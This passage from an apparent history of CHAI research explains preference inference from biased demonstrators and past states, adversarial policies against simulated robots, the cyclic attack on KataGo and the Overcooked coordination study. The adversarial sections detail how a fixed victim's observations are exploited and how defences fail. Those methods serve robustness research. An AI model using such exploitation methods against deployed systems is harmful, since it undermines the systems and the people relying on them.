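The simulated people were 12 programs that moved around randomly generated 14 × 14 grids, in which 7 squares carried a positive or negative reward. One program planned optimally, and another saw only nearby rewards. Two discounted the future in a way that made them prefer a smaller reward once it was close. One of these did not account for that change when planning, and the other took a long detour to stay away from the smaller reward. An overconfident program underestimated its chance of slipping onto a bad square, and an underconfident one overestimated it. The other six were copies of these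 with random noise in their choices.

The learned human model was a *value iteration network*, a neural network whose layers imitate the backward calculation that solves an MDP. In the version with known rewards, the researchers first used 7,000 examples to train the network to predict a program's behaviour from the reward. They then held the network's weights fixed and, for each of another 1,000 examples, adjusted a guess at the unknown reward until the network's output matched the observed behaviour. In the version without known rewards, they first trained the network on simulated optimal behaviour and then adjusted the weights and the guessed rewards together.

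They scored each method by planning optimally for the inferred reward and measuring how much of the maximum true reward the plan earned. The first two columns below show the averages of their figures for the individual programs.

| Human model | Six programs without noise | Six programs with noise | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained to assume optimal behaviour | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
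| Network trained to assume noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Network that learned the bias, some rewards known | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Network that learned the bias, no rewards known | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Exact planner that assumes near-optimal behaviour | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but Shah and colleagues concluded that this benefit was much smaller than the loss from replacing an exact planner with a network. They based this on the optimal program alone, where the exact planner earned 98.1 percent and the network that had learned from known rewards earned 86.9 percent. Their full results don't support so strong a conclusion. The exact planner did better on all six programs without noise, including the five biased ones, but it earned only 8.7 percent on two of the noisy programs and did worse than the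 learned models overall. It was better when its assumption about the person was roughly right, but could be far worse when it wasn't.

A further test illustrates the impossibility proof. Without the initial training on optimal behaviour, the network that adjusted weights and rewards together earned only 2.6 percent of the possible reward, yet it predicted behaviour better. For the optimal program, it predicted 72.4 percent of actions correctly in new grids, compared with 63.6 percent when it had the initial training. An engineer who compared only the predictions would therefore have chosen the model that had learned almost nothing about what the person wanted.

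The study is limited evidence about people because its demonstrators were all simulated, and each had a single bias that stayed the same in every task. Real people may use different shortcuts in different tasks. Biases can also help a robot infer what a person prefers, if the robot models those biases correctly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so her choice doesn't show which she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. A robot can infer her preference from that choice, but only if it already models her as an optimist.

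### From exact inference to learned approximation

In one line of work, CHAI researchers developed an exact method into one that uses neural networks. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that a robot usually arrives in a place where people have been acting for some time. If Alice tells a robot to go to the purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the way, the robot can still infer from the intact vase that she probably cares about vases, because otherwise she would probably have broken it by now.

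Suppose Alice has crossed the room once. The probability that she would have walked through the vase and broken it is 0.7 if she didn't care about it and 0.05 if she did. A robot that began with even odds on whether she cares would see the intact vase and raise the probability that she does to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.3) = 0.76. After two independent crossings, the probability would be about 0.91. If her path had never gone near the vase, the vase would have survived whether or not she cared, and the odds would remain even.

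The researchers' algorithm, *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past* (RLSP), performs this kind of inference over whole histories. It assumes that Alice is noisily rational and that her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases. For a given set of weights θ, the probability of the present state *s*₀ is the sum of the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to it:

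P(*s*₀ | θ) = Σ over histories ending in *s*₀ of P(history | θ)

The algorithm adjusts the reward weights θ to make the present state more probable, with a prior that keeps them from growing too large. It then adds the inferred reward to the one Alice specified, in a proportion the researchers tuned. On a small grid, it can compute the sum over possible histories exactly by working through the time steps one by one instead of listing every history. This requires the environment's rules, a list of its states, and handwritten features.

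Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with two penalties for side effects, one on any change in the features and one on actions that put other states out of reach. All three methods saved the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, the penalty on change led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stops moving, while RLSP left the train alone. In another test, the robot had no instructions but saw two apples in a basket beside some trees. With RLSP, it inferred that Alice wanted apples picked and kept picking them, while neither penalty gave it a reason to act.

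RLSP failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. The robot learned nothing about the vase and broke it on the way to the door, which both penalties would have prevented. When the researchers removed the robot's knowledge of where Alice had started, it considered histories in which she would have passed the vase, and it then avoided breaking it. The robot could also misjudge what Alice wanted if it was wrong about how long she had been acting. If it assumed that she had spent 100 steps collecting two apples, it concluded that she didn't much want apples. A deeper limitation is that people need some things they did not arrange. The researchers point out that the atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so a robot using this method would not infer that people want to keep it.

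The exact sum is impossible to compute in most realistic environments because there are too many histories. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, approximated it by sampling histories. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, simulates backwards from the observed state using two neural networks, one that predicts the person's last action and one that predicts the state before it. After some number of steps, it simulates forwards using a policy trained on its current estimate of the reward. It then raises the weights of features that are more common in the backward histories than in the forward ones. For example, if the current estimate is that Alice wants the vase broken, the vase breaks in the forward simulations but not in the backward ones, because those must end with it intact. The algorithm therefore lowers the reward for breaking it.

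| | RLSP (2019) | Deep RLSP (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Past histories | Exact sum over all of them | Samples from learned networks |
| Correction for chance events | Included | Dropped, because it averages zero and is expensive to compute |
| Features | Written by hand | Learned from recorded states, except in the grid tests |
| Knowledge of the starting state | Known, or a stated prior | Not used |
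| Rules of the environment | Known | A simulator, plus a learned network for running it backwards |
| Human model | Noisily rational | Noisily rational |
| Form of the reward | Weighted sum of features | Weighted sum of features |

The networks replaced much of the calculation, but the method still relied on the assumption about Alice. The networks also did not allow a more flexible reward, because a single state contains too little information to determine which features matter. A network trained on that state might learn to reward only that exact state. By dropping the starting state, Lindner and colleagues risked another useless answer, in which Alice began where she ended and wanted nothing done, but this did not happen in their experiments.

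With the original hand-written features, Deep RLSP recovered the desired behaviour in every grid where the exact method had done so. The researchers then moved to bodies in the MuJoCo physics simulator. A policy trained by deep RL stood in for the human, and the algorithm was given 1, 10 or 50 states from that policy's runs. On the task of running forwards with a simulated figure called the half-cheetah, Deep RLSP scored 6,917 on average with 10 states, compared with 13,236 for a policy trained on the true reward.

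A much simpler method, which rewarded the agent for keeping its features close to those of the observed state, sometimes did better than Deep RLSP. Given one state from a cheetah running backwards, it scored 12,443, compared with 5,730 for Deep RLSP. But it failed almost completely at balancing a pendulum, where Deep RLSP scored about a third of the maximum and an established imitation method, which was also given the actions, scored the maximum. For the pendulum, the researchers also had to add recordings from an expert to the training data, because an agent that moves at random never balances the pendulum and so gives the networks no examples of balancing to learn from.

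Deep RLSP's advantage was clearest in a skill that is hard to describe with a reward function. From a single state of the cheetah balancing on its front leg, it learned to balance and move slowly forward, though it sometimes fell over. The simpler method produced nothing like the original skill. The researchers judged this by watching videos, because they tried to measure the similarity and got inconclusive results. They also report that the backward networks were hard to train and that errors accumulated over long simulations, so in these tests they simulated no more than 10 steps into the past.

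Deep RLSP lost the exact method's assurance that the inferred reward followed from the stated assumptions, though even the exact method had no theorem guaranteeing that it would save the vase. The researchers could trace the exact method's breaking of the distant vase to Alice's route, but they could only suspect that the short simulations had made the cheetah fall over. The MuJoCo experiments also tested whether an agent could reproduce a skill, not whether it would avoid unwanted side effects, which had been the main use of the original idea.

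### The reasons the researchers gave

In October 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at CHAI and a co-author of all three papers on biases and past states, explained his reasons for the cooperation experiments. He thought assistance games were a sensible framework but far too hard to solve as a whole. Deep RL could not easily learn a person's preferences and coordinate with her at the same time, except in environments with little strategic complexity. He therefore favoured working on the two problems separately.

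Under this division, each kind of research can leave out part of the theory. Researchers who study only preference learning usually omit the second player. Those who study only coordination can give the machine the true reward from the start, as CHAI did in its experiments with the cooking game Overcooked. The machine then has no uncertainty about the objective, so the experiment can't test whether uncertainty makes the machine defer to people.

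Shah called these arguments after-the-fact rationalisations of the research, so they are weak evidence of why it began. He expected the work to affect safety mainly by encouraging other researchers to try to build agents that worked with people, because they would then discover the problems sooner and have more time to fix them. He and his colleagues had cleaned up their code partly so that others would use it.

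CHAI's leadership also wanted to persuade others to adopt its new model of AI, and a theorem about a two-player game with a known prior was unlikely to persuade a company that already had a working product. In the 2020 progress report, Russell and his staff wrote that most AI researchers were unlikely to abandon the standard model without convincing evidence that the new one could replace it in practice. They proposed to build systems, such as recommender systems, digital assistants and personal robots, that would work better under the new model.

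Researchers ran other experiments to expose weaknesses in existing methods. CHAI's first major test of adversarial policies, which Russell co-authored, attacked agents that had seemed robust under other forms of evaluation. The 2020 report describes the result as demonstrating a view already common at the center, that seemingly reliable systems may have serious hidden failures. Researchers could have this reason for running experiments without believing that deep RL was a good way to build assistance-game robots.

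### Whether CHAI made a turn

CHAI still planned to work on theory after it began deep learning experiments. The research agenda in its 2020 report begins with basic theory. One question is whether designers can separate a machine's perception from its decisions in an assistance game, as they can in an ordinary POMDP. Others are whether a sufficiently broad prior over preferences would prevent misspecification, and whether such a prior would make the machine safer but less useful.

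The same report lists the work on adversarial policies under "other research outputs", as work that overlaps with the concerns of the wider AI community. It places the bias study and the Overcooked study among the center's work on assistance games and calls them part of the "first forays into assistance games with actual humans". That description does not fit the bias study, whose demonstrators were all programs.

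CHAI researchers also continued to publish new theory. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), by Hong Jun Jeon, Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan, treats many kinds of human feedback as choices from a set of options. Praise counts as choosing what the robot did, and punishment as choosing what the person had expected instead. The inference from past states becomes one case of this more general formal theory. A clean carpet beside a paved path, for example, counts as a choice by the people who avoided walking on it. At about the same time, other CHAI researchers were trying to extend the inference from past states with neural networks.

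The next progress report, *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022), repeats the aim of provably beneficial systems and again lists the fragility of deep RL in the category of other outputs. This is weaker evidence of continuity than it seems, because much of the overview copies the 2020 text, including a statement that it covers the center's "first four years". The report also mentions new papers on generating training environments for learning agents, one of them co-authored by Russell, so the experimental work had by then extended well beyond a few isolated studies.

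The evidence therefore suggests that the center as a whole added deep learning experiments to its formal work rather than replacing it. "Turn" better describes what some individual researchers did. Shah moved from exact inference on grids to neural networks in simulated bodies within about two years, and Russell co-authored deep RL experiments while continuing to call for proofs. Even the theoretical questions in the 2020 agenda include deep RL's basic tools. One is whether researchers can design reinforcement learning algorithms for assistance games that learn a policy directly, without first building a model of the environment.

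## Adversarial policies: testing trained agents against hostile opponents, from 2019

The theorems on assistance games concern a person and a machine that share one payoff. Game theory has an older guarantee for the opposite case, the *zero-sum* game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In 2019, a Berkeley team that included Russell began testing how far agents trained by deep RL fall short of that guarantee.

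### The guarantee and how to measure a shortfall

Let *u*(π, σ) be a player's average payoff when she follows policy π and her opponent follows policy σ. The most she can secure, whatever the opponent does, is

*v* = max over π of min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

This number is the *value* of the game, and a policy that achieves the maximum is an equilibrium policy. Unlike the theorems on assistance games, this guarantee needs no assumption about how the other player behaves. Cooperative games have no such guarantee, because even the best policy can fail with a partner who behaves unexpectedly.

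*Exploitability* measures how far a policy falls short:

exploitability of π = *v* − min over σ of *u*(π, σ)

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, the value of the game is 0, and a player who chooses each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent. Suppose she instead chooses rock 40 percent of the time and paper and scissors 30 percent each. An opponent who always plays paper beats her rock and loses to her scissors, so she averages 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 a round. Always playing rock would only break even against her, and always playing scissors would lose, so paper is the best reply and her exploitability is 0.1.

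Ordinary testing could easily miss this. She breaks even against a copy of herself and against an opponent who moves at random. A tester who plays half paper and half rock wins 0.05 a round from her, which shows that her exploitability is at least 0.05 but not that it is 0.1. Any opponent's average winnings give a lower bound on her exploitability, and only the best possible opponent is sure to reach the true figure. In a game like Go, with roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, nobody can compute that opponent, so researchers train an opponent and accept the lower bound it gives.

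Self-play seemed a promising way to find an equilibrium because an idealised version of it provably works. In *fictitious play*, a procedure from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of the opponent's past play. In a two-player zero-sum game, these averages approach an equilibrium. Without the averaging, play can cycle forever. If each new rock-paper-scissors player responds only to the previous one, paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors.

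Deep RL does not compute exact best responses, and engineers usually deploy the latest network instead of an average over all the earlier ones. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, so it may stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change of policy helps but a very different policy would. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does cite a proof that a modified form of policy training gets within any chosen distance of equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of states, but this is no practical help with 10¹⁷² states.

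Plain self-play also does worse in some games than in others. *GARIP* (2026) compares training methods on several games, including Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex, by training a new opponent against each finished policy. In one game where plain self-play did not cycle, its policy was the hardest to exploit, and the new opponent beat it only 25 percent of the time.

### Attacks on simulated robots

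Most earlier attacks on deep RL agents altered the agent's input directly, such as by adding faint noise to an image. A hostile driver can't alter what another car's camera records but can choose where to drive. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues therefore limited the attacker to the actions of an ordinary player. They called the agent under attack the *victim* and the opponent they trained against it the *adversary*.

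Their victims were networks that a team at OpenAI had already trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. Gleave (2020) explains in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* that they chose these victims because self-play is a popular way to approximate a policy that no opponent can exploit. The games ran in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and each agent received data on its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints.

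The victim's policy stayed fixed throughout the attack, which made the problem much simpler. The next state of a two-player game depends on the actions of both the adversary (α) and the victim (ν). If the victim's action always comes from the same policy π_ν, the adversary faces the next-state rule

*T*_α(*s*, *a*_α) = *T*(*s*, *a*_α, *a*_ν), where *a*_ν is drawn from π_ν(*s*)

This is an ordinary MDP with one decision-maker, and the victim is part of the environment. The prankster in the hospital faces the same kind of problem once he has watched the cart long enough to know that it always turns right. Solving this MDP exactly would produce the best possible opponent. Deep RL finds an approximate solution and requires access only to the victim's behaviour, not its weights.

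Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary for 20 million timesteps, which took about 8 hours on four processor cores. This was at most 2.9 percent of the victims' training, which ran for between 680 million and 1,360 million timesteps. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each match, based on whether it won or lost.

| Game | Victims | What the adversary did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
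| You Shall Not Pass: a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it | 1 runner | Lay on the ground in contorted positions | Won 86% of matches, against 47% for the normal blocker |
| Kick and Defend: a penalty shoot-out | 3 kickers | Never stood up | Won more often than the normal goalkeepers against most victims |
| Sumo Humans: two humanoids on a round arena | 3 wrestlers | Knelt in the centre | Won 88%, 62% and 45% of matches against the three victims |
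| Sumo Ants: the same contest with four-legged bodies | 4 wrestlers | No effective strategy | Did poorly |

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner fell over even though the adversary never touched it. In Sumo Humans, the first victim usually fell while trying to tackle the kneeling adversary. Against the other two wrestlers, the adversary did worse than the best normal opponents. The researchers had also changed the rules of that game so that a wrestler lost if it fell before its opponent touched it, which had originally counted as a draw.

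The sumo victim that loses 88 percent of its matches is clearly exploitable under the revised rules, because both wrestlers have the same task and an equilibrium wrestler would lose no more than half its matches on average. The runner and the blocker have different tasks, and nobody knows the value of their game. The blocker's 86 percent win rate therefore shows only that the runner and its normal opponent were not in equilibrium, since the blocker could gain 39 percentage points by changing its policy.

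### What made the runner fall

To test whether the adversary had become a strong blocker, the researchers hid its position from the runner and gave the runner a constant reading from a typical starting position instead. The runner then did worse against the normal blocker, as expected, losing 78 percent of matches, but it won 99 percent against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning through what the runner saw.

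Gleave and colleagues contrast this with an idealised Bayesian agent, for which more information never has negative value. The machines in CHAI's theorems are agents of this kind. Hearing the rattle can't make the hospital cart do worse on average, because the cart draws the correct inference from it and could always ignore it. The trained runner lacked this protection because it had learned to react to its opponent's position in ways that helped against normal blockers but were disastrous against this one.

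The victims had trained only against agents that stood up and competed, so any strange opponent might have confused them. To test this, the researchers tried an opponent that moved at random and one that didn't move at all. Both won less than 1 percent of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so unfamiliarity alone can't account for the results there. In Kick and Defend they won 30 to 50 percent of the time, so part of the adversary's success in that game may have come from the kicker's own unreliability.

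The team also examined the victims' *activations*, the numbers that a network computes between its input and its output. They fitted a statistical model to the victims' activations against a normal opponent, then used it to measure how typical the activations were in other matches. The activations were least typical against the adversary, but they were only slightly more typical against the random opponent, which almost never won in two of the three games analyzed. Unusual activations accompany the failures but don't explain them, because relatively few unusual patterns make the victim fall, and the adversary had found one of these.

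The researchers suspected that victims are easier to attack when the adversary controls more of what they observe. Humanoid sumo wrestlers received 24 numbers describing the opponent's joints and four-legged wrestlers received 15, and the adversary did much worse against the four-legged wrestlers. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence, because the comparison involves only two kinds of body and a four-legged body is also harder to topple.

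### Retraining the victim

An obvious defence is to train the victim further against its adversary. When the researchers did this with the runner, the adversary's win rate dropped to around 10 percent. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to handle the normal blocker, while one retrained against both, in random order, got only somewhat worse at its original task.

| Version of the runner | Normal blocker wins | First adversary wins |
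|---|---|---|
| Original | 47% | 86% |
| Adversary's position hidden | 78% | 1% or less |
| Retrained against both opponents | 57% | About 10% |

The researchers then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, and they also beat the original runner. But they used a different method, lying flat and tripping the runner. Gleave took this change as a sign that the retrained runners were meaningfully more robust, because merely confusing them no longer worked. He recommended repeating the process many times, or training against a large and varied population of opponents.

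The experiment gave CHAI a kind of evidence that its theorems had not, because a successful adversary shows that a policy is exploitable without relying on any theory of how the network works. Failing to find an adversary shows very little. For example, the poor results in Sumo Ants may mean that those agents were robust, or only that 20 million timesteps were too few. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no formal guarantee, and note that methods with one were practical only in simple environments.

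### The attack on KataGo

The simulated humanoids played below human level, so better training might have removed the fault. Some of the same researchers, including Gleave and Russell, therefore joined colleagues at MIT and FAR AI, a non-profit research institute, to attack one of the strongest game-playing programs. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) targeted KataGo, the best publicly available program for the board game Go.

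Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. They try to surround territory, and they capture a group of enemy stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then improves on these suggestions by searching through possible continuations. The number of *visits* measures how much it searches for each move. The researchers estimated that the strongest network of the time, without search, matched a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits it was much stronger than any human.

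KataGo is still much stronger than people in normal play. The world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it 2–1 in an exhibition match in July 2026 (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), but he started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favour, worth about 18 points. He had asked for the handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. After his win, he said he still wasn't confident of beating KataGo consistently, even with the handicap.

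Wang and colleagues' first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing that KataGo had used. It won because KataGo would pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When the researchers added a hand-written rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

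They repeated the attack on the version with the rule and obtained a very different adversary. In games against it, KataGo built a large ring-shaped group of stones and evaluated the group as safe when it was in danger. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, and the estimate often fell sharply only one move before the adversary captured the ring. Training this *cyclic* adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

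| KataGo's search (visits per move) | Cyclic adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

These figures are for KataGo without the rule about passing, and the results with the rule were similar. More search helped, but 10 million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. The last figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent.

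An equilibrium player wins at least half its games on average if both sides play black equally often. KataGo lost 97.3 percent of its games to the adversary at 4,096 visits, so its exploitability at that setting is at least 47 percentage points. The adversary is a poor player that loses to human amateurs, who in turn lose to KataGo. Czarnecki and colleagues had argued in 2020 that rankings in real games grow more consistent as skill increases, which gave some reason to expect such loops to become rare among highly skilled players.

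### How realistic the threat is

Some people find the result unsurprising, because an attacker who can practise endlessly against an opponent that never changes should find a weakness. Wang and colleagues agree that KataGo was bound to have weaknesses, since perfect play in Go is out of reach, but they expected self-play to have removed the ones that are easy to find. People had also used KataGo as a playing partner and analysis tool since 2019, and as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited this weakness.

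The attacker needs a victim that stays fixed. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by observing that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce new faults. This defence is fair for a program that anybody can download, but weaker for a service whose operator limits access, watches for suspicious behaviour and updates the model often.

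An attacker does not always need a private copy of the target program, however. The cyclic adversary trained only against KataGo, but it also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an amateur would win practically no games against either.

People were much better than the adversary at exploiting the weakness in other programs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to play the same way without a computer's help. On a public Go server, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo bot unconnected to the researchers. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap in his own favour to win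 by normal means. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and the closed-source FineArt.

At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues independently trained an opponent against a private replica of AlphaZero, the program whose training method KataGo follows. Wang and colleagues report that this opponent won 90 percent of games when the replica did not search and 65 percent when the replica used 800 visits.

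It is less clear how far the results apply outside games. Wang and colleagues say similar failures could be disastrous in financial trading and autonomous vehicles, but they tested neither, and they allow that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Traffic, unlike Go, also isn't a zero-sum game. The Go experiments do establish that a program can play very well on average and still have a serious fault, which was in dispute after the humanoid experiments.

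### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded quickly. From December 2022, he started 0.08 percent of the program's self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, a KataGo network won 94.1 percent of its games against the original adversary without search and all 50 of its games with 32 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half as much compute as its original training. Its win rate recovered to 47 percent against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and it still won by capturing rings.

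In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether a more determined effort to defend Go programs would succeed. They thought Go was an unusually favourable setting because the programs are far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and human novices can easily learn to defend against the cyclic attack. They wanted a program that would not make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid, and that nobody could reliably beat without a lot of computing power.

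They tested three defences. The first was Wu's continuing training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest adversary, and the adversary then trained against the improved KataGo. The third was a new program that used a *vision transformer* instead of the convolutional network found in most Go programs. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches, and some people suspected that this made large rings hard to recognise.

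| Defended program | New adversary | Program's search (visits per move) | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Last adversary of the contest | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
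| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already met. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of its games to its earlier opponents. But the researchers could always train a new adversary that beat it, and in the nine-round test the separately trained adversary used less than 5 percent of the defended program's computing. Almost all the new adversaries won by capturing rings that differed in size, position or contents from the earlier ones. A person would hardly notice these differences and would defend against all the rings in the same way.

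The defences still had some effect. The separately trained adversary won 4 percent of its games once the program searched 4,096 positions a move, and further training no longer helped. The original KataGo had lost nearly every game with the same amount of search. But the last adversary of the contest, which had used more computing power, won 42 percent of its games when the program searched 65,536 positions a move. Someone who tested the program against only the separately trained adversary might have concluded that searching 4,096 positions a move made it nearly safe.

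KataGo also seemed to have become robust after the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds of the contest, because the adversaries trained against those versions did relatively badly. But the final adversary beat every version, including those three. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training and that the versions they faced were no more robust than the rest.

The "gift" adversary exploited an unrelated fault. KataGo gave away two stones for no benefit and then could not recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the study, KataGo's developer wrote that the network's predictions in these positions didn't change when he changed the rule on repetition. The rule almost never matters in normal games, and similar shapes are usually harmless, so he guessed that the network had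 overgeneralised. Because the fault involves only two or three moves, extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the misjudged rings.

### Why the fault persists

The vision transformer results make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause of the vulnerability. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a reader suggested that training would only move a fault of this kind around, and the researchers replied that enlarging the patches in a convolutional network had not helped. The transformer has no such patches, yet the original adversary beat it in 2.5 percent of games without further training, and an adapted adversary won most of its games. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better, but they mainly suspect self-play, in which a program meets only an opponent that shares its blind spots.

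KataGo's developer gave a more specific explanation in the same comments. Fights between large groups can take an enormous number of forms. Self-play explores the normal ones reasonably well but seldom produces rings, and what the network learns from normal fights doesn't transfer well enough to rings. He expected any one adversary to find one or two of the resulting faults, more or less by chance, and miss many others. If he is right, adding examples of known attacks will help only slowly.

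The most recent report suggests that the weakness remains, though the evidence is poor. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo, as saying on a livestream that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. He credited people who had used very weak programs to attack strong ones. The report names AlphaGo as the program he can now beat, but it doesn't give the version, identify the other top programs or include any game records.

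Tseng and colleagues still think a robust Go program may be possible. Defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against all of them. The obstacle is the computing needed to find those attacks. In the nine-round contest, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing because it searches for game situations an agent handles badly instead of training an adversary.

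Other researchers have tried to replace plain self-play with methods closer to equilibrium theory. One such method approximates an equilibrium in the board game Stratego, which has a far larger tree of possible games than Go. Other methods train a population of policies against one another, as Gleave recommended in 2020. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two population methods in a competitive two-player task by training an exploiter against each finished policy. The policies were generally harder to exploit than one trained alone, but each one's exploiter eventually won more than half its games.

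## Overcooked: testing whether trained agents can work with people, from 2019

Self-play had produced agents that beat expert players at Go and StarCraft without playing against a person during training. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) doubted that it would also produce agents that could work alongside people. They built a simplified version of the cooperative video game Overcooked to test this. Shah had hoped that other researchers would reuse the code, and many did, so the original claims can now be checked against several years of results.

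### Why a partner's mistake does more harm than an opponent's

Carroll and colleagues explain their doubt with two small decision trees. In each, the machine chooses left or right, and then the person does. In the competitive tree, the machine gains whatever the person loses. It goes right because the person's best reply there leaves it with 3, and the best reply on the left would leave it with less. The person makes a mistake, and the machine gets 7 instead. In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. The machine goes left, where the person's best reply would give each of them 8. The person makes a mistake, and both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

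The 3 was a minimum and the 8 was a maximum, and the same contrast holds in general. Let *u*(π, σ) now be the machine's average score with a person who follows σ, and let π₀ and σ₀ be an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing policy alone. In a zero-sum game the person's score is −*u*, so no change of σ can lower *u*. In a shared-payoff game her score is *u* itself, so no change of σ can raise it:

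- zero-sum: *u*(π₀, σ) ≥ *u*(π₀, σ₀) for every σ
- shared payoff: *u*(π₀, σ) ≤ *u*(π₀, σ₀) for every σ

The first line is the minimax guarantee, which limits how badly an equilibrium player of Go can do against any opponent. The second line sets no such limit for an agent paired with an unexpected partner.

Choosing the policy with the best worst case doesn't help a machine in Overcooked. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that a hostile partner can often block the serving hatch so that no soup gets through. The worst-case score is then 0 for every policy, including one that does nothing.

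Shared-payoff games can also have several equilibria whose policies are incompatible, as with the hospital carts that keep left and those that keep right. This problem doesn't arise in two-player zero-sum games, where any equilibrium policy for one player is in equilibrium with any equilibrium policy for the other.

### The kitchen and the two cloned players

Two players control cooks on a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps, put the soup on a plate and carry it to the hatch, which earns both players 20 points. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The five layouts make coordination difficult in different ways.

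| Layout | Main difficulty | Recordings of two people |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The players share a small space and easily collide | 16 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each player is better placed for different tasks | 17 |
| Coordination Ring | Both players travel around a narrow loop | 16 |
| Forced Coordination | Neither player can make and serve a soup alone | 12 |
| Counter Circuit | The efficient method is to pass onions over a counter, which is not obvious | 15 |

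The researchers recorded pairs of people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each recording lasted about 1,200 timesteps. They dropped pairs that scored below roughly what one person could have achieved alone.

They then randomly split the recordings for each layout into two groups and trained a behaviour-cloning network on each group. Agents could train with one network, the *training clone*, and were tested with the other, the *test clone*, which stood in for a person. With a single clone for both, an agent might have scored well merely by learning that clone's habits.

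The clones were crude models. Because there were so few recordings, the researchers gave them 64 hand-designed features, such as the position of the nearest onion, instead of the full state of the kitchen. Clones sometimes walked into each other indefinitely, so the researchers wrote a rule that made a clone act at random after three timesteps in the same position. Pairs of clones mostly scored about as well as average people in the first three layouts, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

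### Scores in simulation

Carroll and colleagues trained two kinds of agent without human data. One learned by self-play and the other by *population-based training*, in which three networks trained with one another, and a modified copy of the best regularly replaced the worst.

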